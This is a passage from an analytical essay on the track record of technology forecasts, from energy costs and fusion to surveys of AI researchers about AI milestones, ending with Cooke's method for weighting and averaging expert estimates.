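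Both methods were too pessimistic. Their median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies, which Meng and colleagues attribute to government policies and market changes across the energy sector. Five out of six is weak evidence of a general bias. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five out of six independent ones would be too high about 11% of the time. The six cases were not independent, because the same climate policies helped several of the technologies. With an average correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent cases.

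A repeated survey of wind energy specialists found an error in the same direction. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. By 2020, the experts' central estimate of the cost of wind power in 2050 was half what it had been five years earlier.

### Scoring old forecasts

Other researchers have scored old forecasts of whole technologies. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would be correct if the event happened between 2004 and 2016.

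New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists the nine features of forecasts that Fye and colleagues compared, including the field, the maturity and complexity of the technology, and the country the forecast came from. The researchers found that only the time span and the method clearly affected accuracy. Numerical methods predicted dates most accurately, while expert forecasts were the most likely to name something that eventually happened. Experts therefore seem to be better at judging whether a technology will arrive than when.

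In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright revisited 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of technologists judged how many had arrived. A smaller 2011 study checked 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care, half of which were predictions that something would not happen.

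The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of which was a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true).

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
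|---|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts from many publications | up to 10 | within 30% of the time span | 38–39% |
| The same collection | 11 or more | within 30% of the time span | 14% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | up to 33 | "good and timely", in a panel's judgement | under 50% |
| 18 predictions on mental health care | 30 | assessment in 2011 | 72% |
| 81 statements on military technology | 20 to 29 | a working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

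In Fye and colleagues' collection, accuracy fell steeply as forecasts looked further ahead. But the two sets of forecasts with the best scores looked 20 to 30 years ahead, so the scoring rules must matter a great deal. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if anyone in any developed country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, however long before 2020. One forecast was that a drone would carry a laser designator, and the US Army had been developing such a drone, the Aquila, in the 1980s. Nobody can tell how much skill a score of 76% requires without a baseline, such as the score of a layman who predicts that whatever is in development will work.

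Kott and Perconti also removed the original authors' caveats, changing "It is possible, if research goes well" to "will be available", so it is impossible to check whether those authors were appropriately confident. The graders had to guess what some of the statements meant. On the other hand, the sources contradicted each other, so a perfect score was impossible. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another said no ground or air vehicle would have one.

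A still looser standard counted a statement as correct if it named an area where research had advanced and was continuing, and 89% of the statements met it. By that standard, Bhabha's forecast of fusion power within twenty years would have counted as correct in 1975. The pair nevertheless concluded that long-term forecasts can be quite accurate, and in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) they recommended such forecasts to NATO planners. Their conclusion seems too generous for anyone who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

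Their comparison between fields is more useful, because the same graders applied the same rules to every field. Statements about sensors, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright had found a similar pattern, with about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct but fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that people in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, and only had to assume this would continue.

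Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 about a data store "with wide access". Others are precise but lack matching data. One predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over, but the later figures started at age 15. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few had reason to think anyone would check their forecasts.

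Muehlhauser also commissioned Carie Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 research, to do a new study of long-range forecasts, but he advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which can produce odd results. In 1972, for example, someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The forecast was wrong, because the level in 2000 was about 370. But the level reached 380 around 2005, which would count as a success with a 30% margin on a 28-year forecast.

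Better-designed tests exist for forecasts in politics and economics, though most cover only short periods. Philip Tetlock has said that the accuracy of the experts he studied fell toward chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from that description. In a later tournament, superforecasters were roughly as accurate about a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at a year. These results don't show how accurate forecasts are over twenty years.

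### Why difficulty is hard to judge

Predicting when a technology will arrive usually means guessing how much work remains. Fusion researchers underestimated the work partly because they could account only for the problems they knew about. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from the kind of fusion a power station would need. Instabilities in the hot gas had in fact produced them, and the laboratory withdrew the claim within months. Controlling such instabilities took decades, which Bhabha's forecast had not allowed for.

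Even a complete list of problems can make a project look easier than it is, because someone who considers each problem separately may see that each is likely to be solved and expect the project to finish on time. If a reactor depends on solving ten independent problems, each with a 90% chance of being solved by a certain date, the chance of solving all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the list leaves out an eleventh problem with an even chance of being solved, the overall chance falls to about 17%.

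Forecasters who overlook steps predict a technology too early. Those who can't see any way forward tend to predict it too late, because a single idea can remove most of the difficulty. Rutherford correctly judged how much energy it took to split atoms one at a time, but the chain reaction made that irrelevant. The Wrights lost heart in 1901 because their glider produced much less lift than published tables implied. That autumn they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and got better figures, and their next glider flew well.

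A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the wait for a missing idea to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is 20 more rolls, no matter how many have already failed. If each roll stands for a year, there is a 50% chance of success within about 14 years, and the 90% range is 2 to 58 years. The correct forecast doesn't change until the breakthrough happens, so a forecaster who gives no warning hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

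The same reasoning applies to Wright's "fifty years", which on its own could mean two things. He may have meant that flight had a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, with the same chance in each year. That implies about a 2.7% chance of it arriving within two years, so he would have been unlucky. If he instead meant that nobody could possibly fly within ten years, he was badly overconfident.

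Yudkowsky gives two more reasons why experts overestimate difficulty. They judge it by how laborious their work is with present tools, although later tools may make the same work easy. The arrival date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most forecasters know only what is common knowledge in the field. Fusion shows the limits of the second reason, because the forecasts that were too early came from the people who ran the leading projects and knew the most about fusion.

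The amount of effort put into a technology also changes, often in response to results. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a fusion plan with several possible budgets. With the largest, a demonstration reactor could run by about 1990, while with the smallest, practical fusion power might never come. Actual spending later fell below even the smallest budget. For solar and wind power, by contrast, falling costs encouraged governments and companies to build more, which lowered costs further. A technology that starts ahead of or behind schedule can therefore move further from it, so a forecaster who assumes constant effort will give too narrow a range.

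Experts may do better when they describe a technology than when they forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be adapted to its site, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. The projections overlapped with actual costs by 83–100% for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power. The researchers already knew those costs when they ran the test, so it doesn't show that the method works for new technologies. The method also requires enough similar technologies for comparison.

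### How wide, and in which direction

The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is stronger than the evidence that their dates are consistently too early or consistently too late. But only the energy studies tested stated ranges, and we can't tell from them how much wider the ranges for other technologies should be.

Fye and colleagues' results allow a rough check on LEAP's median expert, who expected AGI in 2050, 24 years after the survey. Their rule allows an error of 30%, or about seven years here, so the forecast would be correct if AGI arrived between 2043 and 2057. The expert's quartiles, together with the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, imply a slightly less than 25% chance that it arrives in that window. Only 14% of the long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues' collection were correct by that rule, so the expert's range may be somewhat too narrow. The comparison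 is loose because the collection mixed many kinds of technology and excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. An expert who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive in a particular three-year period in the 2040s would be claiming far more precision than this record supports.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time a technology needed as to underestimate it. That probably understates how often forecasts are too early, since nobody can measure the delay of an event that hasn't happened yet. The bias that other studies find often depends on which statements they collected. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected, so they could err only by predicting something too early or predicting something that never happened. A list of famous dismissals like the one Rutherford made can contain only mistakes in the other direction. Kott and Perconti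 did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a more serious limitation than the vague wording.

We therefore have no good reason to shift all technology forecasts earlier, or all of them later. A correction needs evidence from the same field. Steady trends have made computing forecasts more reliable than most, which is some reason to trust AI forecasts that extrapolate such trends. But Albright's panel judged whether particular products had appeared, while a forecaster of AGI also has to guess how long the trends must continue before a machine can do nearly all mental work.

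## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Some founders of AI research expected the field to succeed within their careers. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists both, along with a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. The site collects only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but these three came from leaders of the field and were wrong by decades.

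In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study mainly showed that experts gave much the same dates as everyone else. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* gives a common summary of this research that goes further, saying that experts were no more accurate than the public.

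### The ten-year questions of 2016

Surveys that asked many researchers about specific tasks made better tests possible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first ESPAI, conducted in May and June 2016. The 352 AI researchers who responded estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Their combined forecasts put 20 of the 32 within ten years, so those 20 dates had all passed by the end of June 2026.

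In 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the forecasts with events. He counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median date and six that were late, and concluded that the researchers had been about right. He was most impressed that they had predicted good high school essays for 2023, the year he gave for the achievement. But the published paper gives 2026 for essays. Alexander seems to have used the medians of the raw answers, whereas Grace and colleagues fitted curves and averaged over two ways of asking the question. By the published dates, AI wrote good essays three years early:

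| Milestone | Median date (2016 survey) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Write clear code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game to a layman | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | by autumn 2026 |
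| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | largely by autumn 2026 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | not by 2023 |

The outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander, and the two in mathematics are an update. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Todd reports that they had solved hundreds of open research problems by October 2026. They can therefore very likely match the best students at the Putnam. The theorem milestone also requires AI to think of the theorems itself, which is harder to check.

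Of the 20 milestones with published median dates up to mid-2026, about eight arrived by their date and five were late, according to Alexander's outcomes. The other seven were due between 2024 and 2026, after he wrote. Some of these, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, have almost certainly happened since. Others, such as a general-purpose robot that can assemble any Lego set, are doubtful. A good median should be too early about as often as it is too late, so the researchers did well on the nearer milestones.

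Forecasters did badly on milestones they thought were decades away, at least in mathematics. AI mastered language and mathematics sooner than they expected, but took longer with physical work and some games.

The same researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. That period ended in 2025 without machines that could do every task, but this is little evidence for or against the 10% estimate.

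### Median forecasts that were too late

In 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same milestones in the same words, and the medians were much less accurate than before. Alexander found that by 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the new median dates and none had come late. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and thought they had misunderstood the question. But that can't explain why they expected the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey to take between four and ten years.

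Alexander points out that researchers gave similar waiting times in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, about three years for tasks that sounded easy and five to ten for tasks that sounded harder. These estimates were roughly right in 2016 but far too long in 2022, so the accuracy of the 2016 medians may be due as much to luck as to skill.

Another group of forecasters missed much of the same progress. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

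| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

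Forecasts made only a year ahead have been better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest on where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years of it, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI reviewed their answers:

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
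|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
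| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

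Forecasters predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting value instead of the correct one, which was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

Respondents to the survey did no better on three questions about danger than if they had answered 50% to each. It asked whether OpenAI's models would reach a higher risk level under the company's safety framework. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three risk levels rose, which gives the medians an average Brier score of about 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time (lower is better).

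The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 edition of ESPAI. According to Todd, its median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the survey, while the median respondent had expected it to take 29 years.

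In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls how remote the prospect of AI solving Millennium problems once seemed. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that if it happened, it would be a good time to panic.

LEAP's panel did somewhat better, on an easier question. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a 60% chance by 2040. The Brier score for the 10% forecast will be 0.81 if the September solution holds. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

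Other forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low as well, mostly by less. The time horizon in this table is the length of software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that AI completes with 80% success:

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd (higher than most of the panel) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd (well above the average) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
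| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the time horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April. Within three weeks, before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model achieved most of the increase that the median expert expected over the rest of the year.

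### Whether the ranges contained the outcome

A median can be too low while the range around it is still wide enough. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters could give 80% ranges, and on average about 77% of these contained the result. These ranges were much better calibrated than those of the Harvard students who guessed at egg production or the experts who forecast energy costs.

The figure has weaknesses, though. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have thought harder about their answers. There were also only seven results to check the ranges against. More than a hundred people gave a range for revenue, but their ranges aren't a hundred separate tests, because one unexpected boom made 42% of them miss.

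For each milestone, the ESPAI respondents gave the dates by which it had a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, which makes an 80% range (Alexander calls it 90%). As of 2023, Alexander had found only one miss in the 2016 survey, the game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been 90% sure AI would master by then. But many of the 90% dates hadn't passed yet, so he couldn't count every milestone that would arrive after its date.

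Of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey, AI had reached nine, eight of them before the date by which forecasters gave a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 should ever come that early. All eight had been reached within a year of the survey, some of them before it began.

Three results fell inside the ranges in Todd's own formal forecasts and two were far above them, but five results are too few to judge his calibration. The evidence on ranges is mixed. Forecasters' ranges did well over a single year on tests with recent scores to extrapolate from, but failed when researchers in 2022 estimated dates for tasks that language models would soon master.

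### Which forecasters did best

Todd ranks company leaders as the most accurate forecasters, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. In his view, someone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

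Todd grades his own forecasts alongside everyone else's and chose which ones to discuss, though to his credit he reports his failures frankly. A bigger problem is that company leaders did not answer the same questions as the panels. Their forecasts come from remarks in interviews and essays, and allowing a six-month forecast up to 18 months is generous. Their first place is therefore much less certain than the order of experts and superforecasters, who answered identical questions.

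The XPT supports that order for AI. Experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in AI, hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on the other two. Forecasters who tend to expect little change may do well on most subjects but poorly on AI.

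Neither group of individuals beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change therefore might not have worked for AI benchmarks.

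Forecasters on the website Metaculus have done worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by a score of 1.25 overall but 0.88 on AI, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

People who expect AGI soon have also done well on short-range questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. But these are only the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, and anyone who scored poorly had a reason to stay anonymous.

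### Forecasts that expected too much

Several confident predictions by prominent people failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous site that tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and marked only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Sam Altman thought AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

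The site tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its hit rate of one in five is a poor estimate of how often company leaders are right. Its results do show that some leaders made large errors, although Todd found leaders only slightly too optimistic overall.

A forecast's grade also depends on who grades it. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that AIs would work more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, call that passage fairly accurate because coding agents were increasingly working on their own. AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's very similar prediction as a miss. Both verdicts are defensible because there is no agreed test for whether AIs have "joined the workforce".

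Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated from the scenario's numerical predictions that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a predicted year of progress would take about 18 months. The predicted top score on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025 was 85%, and the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% depends on averaging by category, such as benchmarks or revenue. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

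In July 2026, with more data, the two raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd, citing a later analysis by the group, puts it at 70–90% and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't necessarily show that their medians were too early.

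The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, also has a mixed record. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it graded its ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction with several conditions must meet all of them to be graded right.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd, who shared that view, finds that they were right. They deserve limited credit, since few technologies change national statistics within 18 months, and anyone who assumed no change would have scored just as well. Forecasters therefore underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but not how soon it would change the economy as a whole.

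### One surprise or several

The many forecasts that were too low may come from only a few mistakes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together, possibly because they all reflect the same underlying ability.

Todd attributes many of his errors to predicting progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, but it did. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress multiplies a low score by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

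Suppose five forecast misses from 2025 and 2026, on FrontierMath, programming contests, time horizons, revenue and the Millennium problem, have an average correlation of 0.7. They would then carry about as much information as 1.3 independent misses, by the formula for correlated outcomes. The true correlation is unknown but surely high.

The failures of the 2022 ESPAI and the XPT probably also share a cause, since both groups gave their forecasts just before ChatGPT appeared. The whole record may therefore contain only two separate surprises, or three if progress in mathematics is counted separately. If each surprise had been equally likely to go in either direction, two would go the same way half the time and three a quarter of the time. That is much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than dozens of independent low forecasts would be.

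A good reply to this argument is that forecasters should not have been too low again in 2025 if the surprise of 2022 had taught them to expect faster progress. LEAP's panel also seems to have underestimated time horizons in spring 2026, after two years of the faster trend. Repeated errors in one direction suggest that people adjust too slowly, even when each round of errors has a single cause. Todd, however, says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate afterwards.

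### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Nearly all the scored questions are about benchmarks and revenue over one to three years, and it is unclear how much they can show about forecasts of AGI arriving in 2035 or 2050.

Epoch AI compared AI Digest survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups forecast the research benchmarks about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The benchmark results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's HLMI date. The AI Futures Project remarks that, on a naive reading, the world is on course for HLMI in 2030 because forecasters with that median date were about right on benchmarks. The same reasoning would also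 support a later date, since the other group was about as accurate.

Forecasters can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who expected AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades. Someone in Erdil's position may expect scores to rise just as fast but think they measure little of what human workers do. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many jobs at once. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests, so a score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

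The XPT found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The comparison did not cover their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which remain unscored. Hadshar, who wrote up those forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports dates for an AI system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The median superforecaster expected it in 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the median expert in 2046 (2029 to 2097).

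The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is some reason to prefer their earlier date, but a modest one, because the groups' records differ on just four related outcomes and only two dozen experts answered the question about dates. The next large set of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

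Some AGI forecasts can't be usefully scored. The last of the *State of AI Report*'s nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so the report's strict rule can't be applied to it in a year's time.

Near-term results are most useful for judging an AGI forecast when they test a reason behind it. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, which is a reason to reconsider any late AGI date that depended on it. The mathematical results are much weaker evidence against a late date that depends on slow progress in tasks with no clear right answer.

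## Correcting an expert estimate for bias and overconfidence

Nobody has a track record of forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, but a reader can use the records of other forecasts to correct an expert's estimate in four ways. The reader can give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, widen an expert's range, move the median, or reserve some probability for the expert's whole model being wrong. Each correction has weaknesses, and a reader who applies all four in full will correct for some errors more than once.

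The curve that Tom Adamczewski calculated for AI Impacts from the 2023 ESPAI answers makes a good example. It combines HLMI and FAOL, and gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These dates are 25, 50 and 80 years after the survey. Finding the chance for any other year requires a full curve, and a lognormal distribution is convenient. It is a normal curve for the logarithm of the waiting time, so it never puts the arrival before the survey. The median is 50 years. On a normal curve, the 20% and 80% points lie 0.84 sigmas from the centre, which gives

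σ = ln(80/25) / (2 × 0.84) ≈ 0.69.

The chance of arrival within t years is then Φ(ln(t/50) / σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. The chance of arrival by 2030 (t = 7) is about 0.2%, and the chance of arrival after 2150 is about 9%.

No respondent gave either of these figures, and other reasonable curves change them considerably:

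| Curve | 20%, 50% and 80% points (years) | By 2030 | After 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 28, 50, 89 | 0.2% | 9% |
| Lognormal with a separate sigma on each side | 25, 50, 80 | 0.8% | 5% |
| Gamma, with k = 2 | 25, 50, 89 | 2.4% | 7% |
| Normal curve in years | 22, 50, 78 | 9% | 1% |

The normal curve is unsuitable because it puts a 6% chance on dates before the survey. But the gamma curve fits the three points slightly better than the plain lognormal and gives about ten times the chance for 2030. The raw answers don't settle which of the two is better, because respondents asked directly for the chance within ten years gave a median answer of 10% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL, while the lognormal gives 1%. A very low probability for an early date may therefore come mostly from the analyst's choice of curve.

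### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Besides the questions the analysts want answered, the experts answer about ten test questions from their own field whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. One test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, the experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

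These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score compares these shares, p, with the shares s that an expert actually achieved on n questions:

calibration = 1 − F(2n · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If one true value falls below the expert's range, four fall in the lower half and five in the upper half, the score is about 0.68. If two fall below the range, two above it and three in each half, the score is 0.10. With three below, three above and two in each half, it is 0.002.

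The information score measures how much more an expert concentrates probability than someone who spreads it evenly over an interval slightly wider than the range of all the experts' answers. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by several powers of ten and information scores by much less, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

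Analysts turn to experts when nobody can look up the answer, so they can rarely check the result directly. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

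Cooke took part in both tests of his method, and earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke object that these researchers removed one question at a time, which biases the test against performance weights. Removing a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it, and the combined forecast is then scored on that same question.

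Researchers also disagree about how much experts differ in skill. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that using test questions to choose experts would probably achieve little. To test whether the differences between experts are only luck, Cooke and his co-authors shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences therefore seem to be real, even if the choice of questions matters more.

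### Averaging the distributions

The same studies suggest a simpler way to reduce overconfidence, which is to average a panel's distributions with equal weights. By Cooke and colleagues' count, about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, but the equally weighted averages were well calibrated. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights. Performance weights scored better overall because they produced narrower ranges, so a reader who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence loses little by weighting everyone equally.

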